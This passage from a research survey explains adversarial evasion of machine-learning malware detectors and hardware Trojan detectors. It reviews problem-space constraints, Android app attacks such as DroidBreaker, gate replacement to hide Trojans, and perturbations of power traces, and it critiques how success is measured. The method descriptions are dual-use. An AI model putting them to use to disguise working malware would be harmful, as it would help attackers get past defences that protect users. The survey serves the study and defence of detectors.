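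Other vectors correspond to no possible object. The EMBER features include the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values, which must add up to 1. Suppose a gradient-sign step raises 150 of them by 0.001 and lowers the other 106 by the same amount. They now add up to 1.044, which no file can produce. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) note in *Tarallo* that the same problem arises with detectors that watch a program run, because not every sequence of recorded actions corresponds to a valid program.

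The gradient also stops at the feature vector. Most small edits to a program leave a yes-or-no feature unchanged until one edit flips it, so the attacker has no gradient to follow from the features back to the code. An image network, by contrast, computes its internal features from the pixels by differentiable operations, so the attacker can follow the gradient from the score back to the pixels. Almost any pixel values within the permitted range also make a valid image.

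Attackers can work around the missing inverse by approximating it, but Aryal and colleagues note that some of the planned changes are then lost when the altered features are mapped back to a file. *PAD* (2023) writes the approximate inverse as φ̃⁻¹ and notes that φ(φ̃⁻¹(x′)) generally differs from x′, although attacks built this way have evaded real scanners. Attackers can instead edit the program first and check the score afterwards. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) favours this approach because every candidate is a program from the start.

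### Four constraints

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attacker has to respect when changing real objects. They write T for a sequence of transformations, so that the altered object is z′ = T(z), and they require whoever designs an attack to specify four things:

- The available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives an example of how uneven these are. Ready-made tools can add sections to a Windows program, but removing a function that the program imports takes the source code, which a customer who buys malware as a service may not have.
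- Preserved semantics means the behaviour that the altered object must still show. For malware, this includes the malicious function.
- Plausibility means that the altered object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change must survive any cleaning that takes place before classification, such as the removal of unused code. If A is such a cleaning step, then A(T(z)) = T(z).

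Pierazzi and colleagues describe attacks from several fields in these terms. Three of them show how much the requirements differ:

| | Photographs | PDF files | Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Changing pixel values within their range | Adding or removing elements of the document | Adding code from other apps |
| Preserved semantics | A limit on the size of the change | The malicious network activity still occurs in a sandbox, an isolated test computer | The added code never runs |
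| Plausibility | A limit on the size of the change | A PDF reader can still open the file | The added code comes from real apps, and the app installs and starts |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | Fails if the defender removes misleading features, such as the presence of fonts | Survives the removal of redundant code |

For photographs, one limit on distance covers both preserved semantics and plausibility. Neither of the other two attacks can rely on such a limit.

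Of the four constraints, only preserved semantics follows from the definition of an adversarial example, which requires the true label to stay the same. The available transformations describe the attacker, and whether the other two constraints apply depends on whether the sample will also face preprocessing or a human analyst. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that neither of these two should be a strict requirement. They say that no machine-learning malware detector has yet implemented the supposedly trivial preprocessing, and that nobody has tested whether human analysts find the altered apps plausible.

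This objection seems right about the definition, but the two constraints are still useful. An attack that leaves an obvious trace will stop working once a defender looks for the trace. The extended version of *Intriguing Properties* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes such traces by replacing the original paper's robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts".

### Side-effect features

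An attacker often has to make more changes than planned to keep the altered sample valid. An added call to a system function may need parameters, a permission and supporting code, and each of these can alter further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features and write them as a vector η. If the original feature vector is x and the planned change is δ, the altered sample has the feature vector x + δ + η.

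Take an invented detector that computes a weighted sum of yes-or-no features. A malicious app, which secretly sends text messages to expensive numbers, scores 1.5. The attacker can add components that are common in harmless apps:

| Change to the app | Effect on the score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.5 |
| Add component A | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| Add component B | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Add component C | −0.4 | −0.1 |
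| Side effect: C needs a new permission | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| Add component D | −0.4 | −0.2 |

In theory, the attack succeeds after three additions. The real app with those additions scores 0.2, so the detector still flags it, and the attacker needs a fourth addition. In total, five features have changed.

Deleting one feature with a weight of +2.0 would have lowered the score from 1.5 to −0.5. But that feature is the sending of text messages, and without it the app is harmless. An algorithm that searched for the closest benign vector, with distance measured as the number of changed features and no other constraint, would make this change.

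Side effects can also help the attacker, because they do not follow the gradient and may move the score either way. They can also differ between apps. For example, component C would not add a feature to an app that already has the permission. This uncertainty gives the attacker another reason to aim for a score well below 0. A score of −0.5 would stay below 0 after a side effect of +0.3, whereas a score of −0.1 would rise to +0.2.

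Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to compute side effects exactly in advance for software. Scano and colleagues disagree in the case of DREBIN. They describe the result of an attack as

x′ = x + Π(Et),

where t records which edits the attacker makes. Each column of the matrix E belongs to one edit and lists the features that it adds (+1) or removes (−1). The projection Π keeps the result a valid vector, for example when two edits add the same feature. In the invented example, the column for component C contains a 1 for C and another for the permission, so its net effect is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. An attacker who knew this would have left C out and added A, B and D, reaching −0.1 with three changes and no side effects.

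For DREBIN, Scano and colleagues could fill in the matrix by matching the text of each edit to the feature names. That is much harder for features such as byte frequencies, which almost every edit changes. The size of the edits also matters. Pierazzi and colleagues add whole pieces of other apps, which bring many dependencies with them, whereas Scano and colleagues add or disguise single components.

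*PAD* reports that, in preliminary experiments, side-effect features did not notably weaken attacks in a refined version of DREBIN's feature space. This is plausible for a detector with thousands of features, many of which indicate a benign app, because the attacker can usually offset an unwelcome side effect with another addition. The attack gets larger and less predictable but remains possible.

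### When does an attack exist?

Γ stands for the four constraints together, and Ω for the limits they place on the feature vector, such as "features can be added but not removed". The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". Pierazzi and colleagues prove one condition that every problem-space attack must meet, and another that guarantees such an attack exists.

The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack exists under the same limits. In symbols, a valid transformation T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and g(φ(T(z))) < 0 can exist only if

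there is a δ ⊨ Ω with g(x + δ) < 0.

A successful attack on the real object changes its feature vector by δ = φ(T(z)) − φ(z). This change satisfies Ω because Γ is at least as strict, and it brings the score below 0, so δ is a feature-space attack.

If a detector's score is a weighted sum and no feature that the attacker can add has a negative weight, adding things to the program cannot lower the score. Checking for this first can save an attacker, or someone testing a detector, a lot of work, because computing scores for feature vectors is much faster than rebuilding programs.

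The sufficient condition requires such a δ and also that

for every δ ⊨ Ω, there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

If the attacker knows how to produce every permitted feature vector exactly and without side effects, an evasive vector always leads to an evasive object. Images come close to meeting this condition, because the attacker can set each pixel separately. Software usually does not meet it, but some of its features may, and the attacker can then restrict the search to those. The keyword counts in the PDF experiment probably meet it, provided that the attacker only adds keywords.

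The gap between the two conditions is wide. An attacker needs only one evasive vector that belongs to a working file, not control over all vectors. In the invented example, the sufficient condition failed because no app had exactly the features of the original plus A, B and C, but the attack still succeeded after component D. For most malware, the only way to find out whether an attack exists is to search for one.

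The search may also fail because no evasive variant exists. *Phantomware* (2026) defines V(m) as the set of all variants of a malicious program m that keep its function, and sets D(v) = 1 if the detector flags the variant v. If D(v) = 1 for every v in V(m), no algorithm can produce an evasive sample. A failed attack could therefore mean either that the search was poor or that the detector catches every variant.

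A malicious sample has far too many variants to test one by one, but a proof can sometimes show that a detector catches them all. For example, if a monotonic detector flags a sample, it also flags every variant that only adds features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* similarly defines robustness as the guarantee that no permitted transformation changes the decision from malicious to benign.

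### Why researchers test equivalence

This assumes that someone can tell whether T(z) still does what z did. No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. A program that could would also be able to tell whether any program P eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. It would compare the original malware with a second version that first runs P in isolation, ignores the result, and then does what the original does. The two versions behave the same if and only if P eventually stops.

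Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to a set of tests, Υ. If B(z, τ) is what the object z does during the test τ, the two versions count as equivalent when

B(z, τ) = B(z′, τ) for every τ in Υ.

A test might run both versions of the program with the same input and compare their output, or record which system functions they call. The result applies only to the tests that were run. Malware that waits for a command from a server might pass every test in both versions because the command never comes.

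Turing's result concerns a checker that works for all programs, so it does not rule out a proof for a particular program. If an edit only adds data that the program never reads or code that never runs, the program's function is preserved by construction. Pierazzi and colleagues relied on this argument for their attack. It is a good argument about the edit as designed, but the tool that makes the edit may contain errors.

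### The Android experiment

To see whether such attacks work on real apps, Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 (152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious). They trained two detectors on a random two thirds of the apps. DREBIN uses a linear SVM, so its score is a weighted sum. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that limits the size of each weight. If no weight may exceed 0.1, for example, an attacker needs at least 16 changes to bring a score of 1.5 below 0.

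The attack assumed full knowledge of the detector. It copied code from benign apps into a malicious one, choosing the pieces whose features would lower the score the most after accounting for their estimated side effects. The added code was placed behind conditions that are never true, so it was visible to a scanner but did not run. To keep the altered apps plausible, Pierazzi and colleagues also restricted the permissions that the attack could add. They altered only malware that the detector had caught, and they tried to give each app a score just below 0 and, separately, one well inside the range of benign apps.

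| Detector | Target score | Malware caught before the attack | Apps that the tool could alter without error | Evasion among those apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just below 0 | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | Well below 0 | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below 0 | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Well below 0 | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

Every app that the attack managed to alter evaded the detector. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool that the attack relied on, produced an error. Pierazzi and colleagues left them out because they attribute the errors to bugs in a research prototype, which don't affect whether the attack is possible in principle. That is reasonable for showing that evasive versions exist, but an estimate of how often this attacker would have obtained one has to include the failures, as the success rates in the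 fourth column do. The failures were also more common where the attack had to add more, so they were not independent of how hard the detector was to evade.

Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than 2,000 seconds. Nearly all of that time was spent changing the code rather than searching among feature vectors. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that someone could offer a service that disguises malware.

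Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, as its designers intended, but it caught none of the completed apps. It was also a weaker detector before any attack, catching only 69% of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, while DREBIN caught 90%.

### Running the altered apps

Pierazzi and colleagues checked the altered apps by installing and starting them on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They call this a smoke test, which shows that an app is not fundamentally damaged but does not check everything the app can do. Scano and colleagues repeated the attack with the published code and tested the results more thoroughly.

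The original code built only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. Scano and colleagues traced this to an incompatibility between two parts of the attack. After they fixed it, all 100 apps built and installed, but none of the 50 they tried to run worked. FlowDroid had added copies of Android's own classes, which the operating system rejected when the app started. After they removed the unnecessary classes, all 50 apps ran.

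An altered app can run without crashing and still behave differently from the original. Scano and colleagues ran each original and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, with the same automatic sequence of taps. They recorded calls to system functions that matter for security, such as those for storing data or using the network. An altered app passed if it did not crash, did not execute the added code, and made all the monitored calls that the original did.

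| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without errors | Also kept the monitored calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after the first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
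| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

ADE and AdvDroidZero are earlier attacks by other researchers, and DroidBreaker is the attack that Scano and colleagues propose. The ADE apps had already been published by its developers, and were used because its code produced no working apps from the new samples. For the repaired attack, the text of *DroidBreaker* gives 38 passes, but its table gives 32.

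These results show that designing an attack to preserve an app's function does not guarantee that it will. The added code was never meant to run, yet 18 of the 50 repaired apps no longer made all the monitored calls. Scano and colleagues suspect that the added conditions themselves disturbed the execution. The apps of Pierazzi and colleagues may still have worked in the original experiment, since Scano and colleagues found that the attack depends heavily on the versions of several software tools. They were also comparing rival attacks with a method of their own.

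Some of the mismatches may also be due to chance. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the same malware can behave quite differently each time it runs, so a sensible baseline is how often the original matches itself when run twice. Their attack targets detectors that record a program's calls to the operating system while it runs. It adds an average of 27 calls and deletes none, because deleting a call could destroy the program's function. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered program evaded the detector when they ran it again, which it did in up to 99% of cases. The original behaviour survived in 89% of cases.

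An attack's measured success can depend on the test used. With up to 40 queries per app, AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN in 84% of cases, but Scano and colleagues estimate that only 48% of its attempts produced an app that evaded the detector and still worked. For DroidBreaker, the figures are 94% and 86%. Scano and colleagues calculated the lower figures by multiplying the evasion rate by the share of tested apps that passed the functionality test, which assumes that evasive apps break as often as the others. If the attacks that add the most code are the most likely to evade detection and also to break the app, the true figures are even lower.

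A test can fail for reasons other than the attack. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that stopped working when Scano and colleagues unpacked and repacked them without changing anything. In the other two, the monitoring software could not reconstruct the calls.

Weaker checks are still in use. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) evaluates a defence against attacks that it describes as preserving the functionality of Windows programs. Its evidence is that 87% to 96% of the altered files passed structural checks, such as whether the table of imported functions was intact. A file can pass all of these and still do nothing harmful. The paper reports an overall attack success rate of 24.9%, but this figure seems to deduct broken files twice. Multiplying the evasion rate of 29.3% by the combined pass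 rate of 92.4% gives about 27%, and multiplying by the pass rate again gives 24.9%.

### Does a small change keep the function?

A small change to a photograph usually preserves its true label, but a small change to a program may not. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, the hexadecimal byte 74 can mean "jump if equal" and 75 "jump if not equal". Changing the single bit that differs between them reverses a decision, and ransomware altered in this way might skip every file it was supposed to encrypt.

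Scano and colleagues found a similar case in ADE. It inserted a web address, a harmless piece of text, into an app but stored it in a place that cannot hold text. This one faulty line made the app unusable.

Large changes, however, can leave a program working. The repaired version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack altered an average of 913.5 components per app and made the apps 24% larger, an increase of about 1 MB. All 50 apps in the test ran, and most kept the monitored calls. If a program never reads the data at the end of its own file, an attacker can add one byte or ten million there without changing how the program works.

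Whether the malware still works after an edit depends more on where the edit falls and what the program does with it than on the edit's size. Each addition is another chance for a tool to make a mistake, which may be why FlowDroid failed more often when the attack had to add more features. But a more reliable tool can make a large change safely.

A change can be small in feature space but large in the file. The repaired attack changed an average of 20.7 features against DREBIN and 26.6 against Sec-SVM, but altered more than 900 components. The estimates made beforehand were only 5.0 and 13.3 features, because they left out much of what FlowDroid would add. DroidBreaker, which can also disguise existing components, changed an average of only 1.0 feature against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. It altered 8.6 components per app and made the apps just 0.17% larger.

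### What a distance limit can still show

Sec-SVM's designers measured its robustness by the number of features that an attacker has to change. By that measure it is clearly better than DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the measure overstates Sec-SVM's robustness, because one piece of copied code can change many features at once and their attacker can add several pieces in a few minutes. They also found that the altered apps that evaded Sec-SVM were much like those that evaded DREBIN in properties such as size.

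Under the necessary condition, the absence of a feature-space attack rules out a real one only if the attacker actually faces every limit in Ω. "At most 20 changed features" is not such a limit if an app with 27 changed features works just as well. A researcher who imposes it may find no attack and conclude that the detector is safe, even though the search excluded attacks that change more features.

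However, a distance limit can rule out evasion within its range without anyone testing which variants still work. The working variants within a distance ε of a file are only some of the points within that distance, so if no point within ε has a score below 0, no working variant does either. For the detector with weights of at most 0.1, changing 15 or fewer features cannot get a file with a score of 1.5 labelled benign, whatever the change does to the program, but this guarantee does not cover changes to 16 or more features.

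Distance can also be a measure of effort when the two rise together. DroidBreaker changes features almost one at a time, so the increase from 1.0 to 6.2 indicates that Sec-SVM makes this attacker do more work. Distance also reflects effort for a spammer who has to choose every extra word and loses some of the sales pitch each time. For an attacker who copies in whole pieces of other apps, a better measure would be the number of queries, the running time, or the share of altered apps that still work.

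## Why the altered sample must also pass other detectors

Evading the target model gains the attacker little if the changes make the sample easier for another check to catch. An altered program that still works and scores below 0 has evaded one model, but it may also have to pass a signature scan, a monitor that tracks its behavior as it runs, and a person who decides whether to open it. A hardware Trojan faces a similar series of checks, from design review to tests on the finished chip.

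### What "undetectable" can mean

"Undetectable" can mean that the target model misses the sample, that a person notices nothing odd, or that other automatic checks miss it too. Only the target model's error is part of the definition of an adversarial example. The other automatic checks look for different things:

| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Signatures | A pattern or fingerprint of a known threat |
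| Behavioural analysis | Harmful actions while the program runs |
| Anomaly detection | Features unlike those of ordinary inputs |
| Functional testing | Wrong outputs for a set of test inputs |

A sample can pass one of these checks and fail another. In *MAB-Malware*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) altered 30 ransomware programs to evade the static scanners of three commercial antivirus products. When they ran the programs, two of the products blocked them.

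A learned model can detect an altered file that signatures miss. Song and colleagues found that changing a single byte got 33 samples past one product, 32 past another and 3 past the third. A product may recognise a file by its hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever any byte does. No one-byte change got a sample past the EMBER model, whose features mostly summarise the whole file.

A file can also fool a classifier and look stranger than before. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that adds functions with no effect on what the program does. One of its targets was MalGraph, a neural network that examines which functions in a program call which others. MalGraph labelled the altered files benign, yet in its internal representation they lay farther from benign files than the original malware had. An anomaly detector working on the same representation might have caught them. (The comparison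 uses a two-dimensional projection that keeps only 29% of the variation, so it is suggestive at most.)

People and machines also detect different things. The handwritten digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered with a budget of 0.25 fooled the network, although anyone could see the changes. Conversely, a scanner can recognise a malicious attachment that looks like an ordinary invoice to its recipient. Song and colleagues think ordinary users are unlikely to notice changes to malware as long as it behaves as before.

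Functional testing misses most hardware Trojans, even undisguised ones. If a Trojan activates only when a 32-bit signal takes one particular value, a million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of triggering it. A detector that examines the wiring could still find the trigger.

### The case for few changes

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* explains that attackers commonly keep the perturbation small to avoid suspicion and changes in behaviour. Song and colleagues also minimise their changes, but they do so to learn which edits matter and what the classifier relies on, and to reduce the risk of breaking the program, rather than to hide the changes. Concealment is a reason to make few changes only if some other check might find their traces.

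Quiring and colleagues won the Microsoft competition with a system that included such checks. The system flagged a file if the gaps between its sections, which normally contain only zeros, held other data, if the data appended at the end made up too much of the file, or if two sections were identical. One attacker added content from harmless programs and got no sample past the whole system. Another added digital signatures that the attacker had issued, which worked for 18% of the files. These results can't be attributed to the trace checks alone, since the system also contained several malware classifiers.

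A simple calculation shows why the number of changes might matter. If a reviewer notices each change with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, then n changes all go unnoticed with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is 70% for 7 changes and 36% for 20. More changes may also make it easier to evade the target model, so the attacker faces a trade-off. With invented evasion rates, and assuming that the two outcomes are independent, it might look like this:

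| Number of changes | Evades the target model | Goes unnoticed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 86% | 34% |
| 7 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 34% |

The attacker would do best to stop at about seven changes. But this assumes that the reviewer notices each change independently, which is doubtful. If all 20 changes use the same trick, the reviewer will spot all of them or none, depending on whether they know the trick. If there is a 5% chance that they know it, 20 changes go unnoticed 95% of the time, the same as a single change.

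Changes that would each go undetected alone can also be detected in combination. Suppose each edit appends data equal to 1% of the original file, and a check flags any file that is more than 10% appended data. A file with seven edits passes because its share is 6.5%, but twenty edits raise the share to 16.7% and the file is flagged.

Sometimes a larger change makes a sample look more typical. The mimicry term that Biggio and colleagues used against PDF scanners relies on this idea. Suppose an anomaly detector flags programs that consist mostly of encrypted data, and a 100 KB malicious program contains 80 KB of it. Adding 20 KB of ordinary data reduces the encrypted share to 67%, which the detector still flags. Adding 100 KB reduces it to 40%, and the program passes. However, appended data now makes up half of the program, so the check for appended data would flag it. The best size for a change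 therefore depends on which checks the sample will meet.

### Replacing gates in a hardware Trojan

A vendor who hides a Trojan in a circuit block may have access to the same detection system as the buyer. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore assume that the vendor can submit Trojan nets and read the resulting probabilities but cannot see the model's structure or weights.

The vendor has to change the circuit to change its features, but arbitrary rewiring might break the Trojan or the surrounding product, and testers or users could notice. The attack therefore replaces gates with logically equivalent circuits, which give the same output for every input.

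For example, a signal that passes through two inverters comes out unchanged. A gate that outputs 1 only when all four inputs are 1 can be replaced by three smaller gates that compute (a AND b) AND (c AND d). No test that compares outputs can distinguish the two versions. But the three-gate version has an extra level of logic, which changes the number of gate inputs at each distance from nearby nets and so changes those nets' features.

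The attack chooses from 16 replacement patterns. Hasegawa and colleagues allow one of them only because a Trojan does not have to meet strict operating conditions, so that replacement would not be safe in the rest of the chip.

To choose among the possible replacements, the attack uses a concealment measure from earlier work, the Trojan-net concealment degree (TCD). If f(xₑ) is the probability that the detector assigns to Trojan net e, and the Trojan has n nets, then

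TCD = (1/n) Σ log f(xₑ).

Lower values mean that the detector considers the nets less likely to belong to a Trojan. Hasegawa and colleagues generalise the measure with a parameter α. The original TCD corresponds to α = 1, while α = 2 squares the logarithms and so gives even more weight to nets with very low probabilities. The version with α = ∞ takes only the largest logarithm, which belongs to the most suspicious net. An invented Trojan with two nets shows the difference:

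| Probabilities of the two nets | TCD with α = 1 | TCD with α = ∞ | Nets flagged at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.11 | 2 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | −1.06 | −0.92 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.001 | −3.51 | −0.11 | 1 |

With α = 1, the bottom row ranks as the best concealment because one extremely low probability outweighs the other, even though the detector still flags a net. With α = ∞, the middle row ranks best, and there the detector misses the whole Trojan.

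The algorithm tries every permitted replacement on every Trojan gate it has not yet changed, keeps the one that lowers the measure most, and repeats this up to K times. Hasegawa and colleagues limit the number of replacements because many changes would make the altered circuit easier to detect. In the experiments, however, they chose K by how far detection had fallen, using K = 5 for one benchmark and K = 4 for the other. The limit is a plausible precaution, but it doesn't estimate what a reviewer would notice, because they did not measure how the chance of discovery grows with each replacement.

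Other detectors may still catch an altered circuit that is logically equivalent to the original. Extra gates can change the circuit's power consumption and signal delays. A method based on how often signals switch could still find the Trojan, because the replacements don't change the values of the original signals. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest combining such a method with one that examines structure.

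### How well did the replacements hide the Trojans?

Hasegawa and colleagues tested the attack on 14 Trust-Hub circuits, with 410 Trojan nets and 41,024 normal ones. They also used 15 circuits from a collection called TRIT-TC, with 86 Trojan nets and 24,141 normal ones. They trained a new model for each circuit on all the others in the same collection. R-HTDetector is the version with adversarial training. The averages over circuits were:

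| Circuits | Detector | True positive rate, unmodified Trojans | True positive rate under attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Hub | Ordinary | 75.2% | 42.2–50.2% | 3.2% |
| Trust-Hub | R-HTDetector | 83.5% | 78.3–85.6% | 5.4% |
| TRIT-TC | Ordinary | 79.2% | 32.3–32.8% | 4.1% |
| TRIT-TC | R-HTDetector | 94.9% | 74.4–79.8% | 14.7% |

The ranges cover the three versions of the concealment measure. In their introduction, Hasegawa and colleagues give 61.8% as the largest fall in the true positive rate on Trust-Hub. Their detailed results include a slightly larger fall of 64.1 percentage points, from 100% to 35.9%, for one circuit.

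The most effective attack lowers R-HTDetector's detection rate by about five points on Trust-Hub, where it catches 83.5% of unmodified Trojan nets, and by 20 points on TRIT-TC. The R-HTDetector paper considers the detector robust because it still catches more than 78% of the altered nets on Trust-Hub, while the ordinary model catches 75.2% of the unmodified ones.

These rates also measure the share of Trojan nets flagged, while a buyer wants to know whether the block contains a Trojan at all. On the circuit RS232-T1000, the ordinary model's rate fell from 100% to 58.7%. The percentages are consistent with a fall from 36 out of 36 nets to 27 out of 46, since the replacements add nets to the Trojan. With only about five false alarms in this circuit, an engineer who looked at the results would be unlikely to miss the 27 flagged Trojan nets.

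The ordinary model still flagged at least one net of every Trojan in the Trust-Hub set. On TRIT-TC, where the Trojans are much smaller, the attack completely hid three of the 15. It completely hid none from R-HTDetector. Measured by how many whole Trojans it hid, the attack was far less successful than the average rates suggest, provided that someone checks the flagged nets.

That proviso depends on the number of false alarms. The rates for the individual TRIT-TC circuits imply about 950 falsely flagged nets for the ordinary model and 3,400 for R-HTDetector. On one Trust-Hub circuit with 15 Trojan nets, both models flagged around 30% of the 6,407 normal nets. A vendor might hide an unaltered Trojan among so many false alarms.

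The Trust-Hub averages probably also overstate how well either model would do on an unfamiliar circuit. Seven of the 14 circuits are versions of the same host, RS232, and the training data for each included the other six. The ordinary model caught at least 96.6% of the unmodified Trojan nets in these seven circuits, but between 8.3% and 81.8% in the rest. This fits the finding of Xiao and colleagues that sibling circuits in the training data inflate detection rates.

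Hasegawa and colleagues also give a proof that R-HTDetector identifies every Trojan net altered by this attack. They assume that adversarial training uses the most harmful alteration of each net, that the model classifies both this version and the original correctly, and that it then classifies every intermediate version correctly. These assumptions need not hold for a circuit outside the training data. On one TRIT-TC circuit, R-HTDetector caught all the unmodified Trojan nets but only 38.5% to 53.8% of the altered ones.

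The description of the test is not entirely consistent either. One passage says that the attacker designs the alterations against the ordinary model, and another says that the attacker designs separate alterations against each model. The results for R-HTDetector are much more impressive if the second description is correct.

### A detector that measures power

A chip's buyer can also look for Trojans after manufacture by recording a power trace, the chip's power consumption over time. In *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace*, Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani (2024) attacked a neural network that classifies such traces without needing a known clean chip for comparison. They used six Trojans in circuits that perform AES encryption.

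Here the perturbation is additional power consumption. The attacker adds circuitry that draws power in a chosen pattern. This can raise the power trace at any moment but never lower it, so every entry of the perturbation must satisfy 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε. The same pattern must work for every recording, because the attacker builds it into the chip in advance.

Before the attack, the detector recognised 92% to 100% of the traces from active Trojans, depending on the Trojan. After an attack limited to at most 2 milliwatts, it recognised none. Omidi and colleagues simulated the results for custom chips and measured them for FPGAs, which users can reconfigure. The attack needed up to 6.9 milliwatts when the pattern no longer had to start at a fixed point in the recording.

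They also tried to keep the added circuitry small, because other checks could easily expose a large addition. For custom chips they reduced it to one transistor, although this count leaves out the memory that stores the pattern. The experiments tested the result only against power analysis, so they don't show whether a detector that examines the netlist would notice the new parts.

A frequency filter exposed some of the altered traces. The pattern contained rapid variations that ordinary traces lack, and the defender can remove these before classification:

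| Trojan | Recognised before the attack | Recognised under attack, with the filter | Budget without the filter | Budget needed to defeat the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-T500 | 91.9% | 47.7% | 1.2 mW | 35 mW |
| AES-T600 | 93.9% | 32.6% | 1 mW | 35 mW |
| AES-T700 | 100% | 100% | 1.2 mW | 11 mW |
| AES-T800 | 100% | 100% | 2 mW | 12 mW |

For AES-T500 and AES-T600, the filter neutralised the perturbation but also removed much of the evidence, so the detector did equally badly on unaltered traces. For the remaining two Trojans, Omidi and colleagues found no filter that restored acceptable accuracy.

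An attacker who knows about the filter can restrict the pattern to frequencies that pass through it. This takes six to 35 times as much power, which makes the pattern easier to notice. Adversarial training reduced the effect of weak patterns but not of strong ones, and it made the detector less accurate on ordinary traces. Neither defence ruled out evasion, but the filter made it considerably harder for four of the six Trojans.

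### Detectors built to spot adversarial examples

A defender can train a second model to recognise altered inputs instead of making the original model more robust. If g and h are the scores of the original and new detectors, the altered sample x′ must satisfy both g(x′) < 0 and h(x′) < 0 to evade them. An attacker who ignores h may well fail, but one who knows about it can target both detectors by minimising the larger of the two scores.

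In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting altered images. Many of these methods looked for statistical properties that seemed typical of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten by adapting their attack to each one. These properties were specific to the attacks that earlier researchers had used, and an attacker could avoid them.

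Florian Tramèr gave a more general reason for caution in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Suppose a classifier can reject an input as suspicious, and for any original x that it handles correctly, it either labels an altered version within distance ε correctly or rejects it. It also accepts x itself. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust within ε/2:

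1. Given an input z, search all points within ε/2 of z for one that the original classifier accepts.
2. Return the label of that point.

If z lies within ε/2 of x, the search must succeed, because x is one of the points searched. Every point in the search also lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so any label the classifier accepts there is correct. "Nearly" refers to two limitations: the distance halves, and the search may take impossibly long. The construction therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier. But if a detector's claimed results would imply a classifier far more robust than any researchers have built, there is good reason to doubt the claim.

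For malware the connection is simpler. If the owner blocks every file that either model flags, the two models together form a single malware detector. If no altered malware within distance ε can get past both, that combined detector is robust within ε, without any search or reduction in distance. So detecting adversarial examples this well is no easier than building a robust malware detector, because it is one way of building one.

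Recent malware results show how false alarms limit this approach. *PhantomCall* tested structural checks for the traces of its own attack. The checks caught 100% of the altered files but also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of harmless ones. Making a file-size check raise fewer alarms did not help. At its strictest setting, it flagged 5.6% of the altered files and 5.1% of harmless ones, barely better than flagging files at random. A small change to the attack also reduced another check's detection rate to 0% on the samples made for one of the target models.

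Quiring and colleagues' system did better in this respect, since the competition allowed at most 1% false positives. However, its attackers did not know which traces it checked for. It checked only the most common places to hide unused content, so an attacker who knew which places it checked could look for others.

### When several layers examine the same file

Layered detection can work well even if every layer is imperfect. Suppose three layers miss 10%, 20% and 50% of malicious files. If their errors are independent and any layer can block a file, only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1% get through. If every file that the best layer misses also gets past the other two, 10% get through, the same as with the best layer alone.

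Layering detectors also increases false alarms. Three layers that each flag 1% of harmless files can together flag up to 3%. A defender who must keep the total below 1% has to make each layer more lenient, which loses some of the extra detection that layering provides.

One layer can also decide whether another examines the file. In Gmail's malware detection system, the neural network Magika identifies a file's type and sends the file to a classifier that specialises in that type. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker who fools Magika can have the file sent to the wrong classifier and so avoid the harder task of fooling the right one. Multiplying the layers' error rates would miss this weakness, because it assumes that every layer examines every file.

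### Research models and commercial products

Song and colleagues tested their reinforcement-learning attack, mentioned earlier, on both kinds of target. They selected 5,000 malware samples that more than 80% of VirusTotal's products recognised, and counted evasions only among files that the target had detected before they were altered. The attack evaded EMBER and MalConv in most cases, but in a test using 1,000 samples it evaded the static scanners of three leading commercial products in 32% to 48% of cases.

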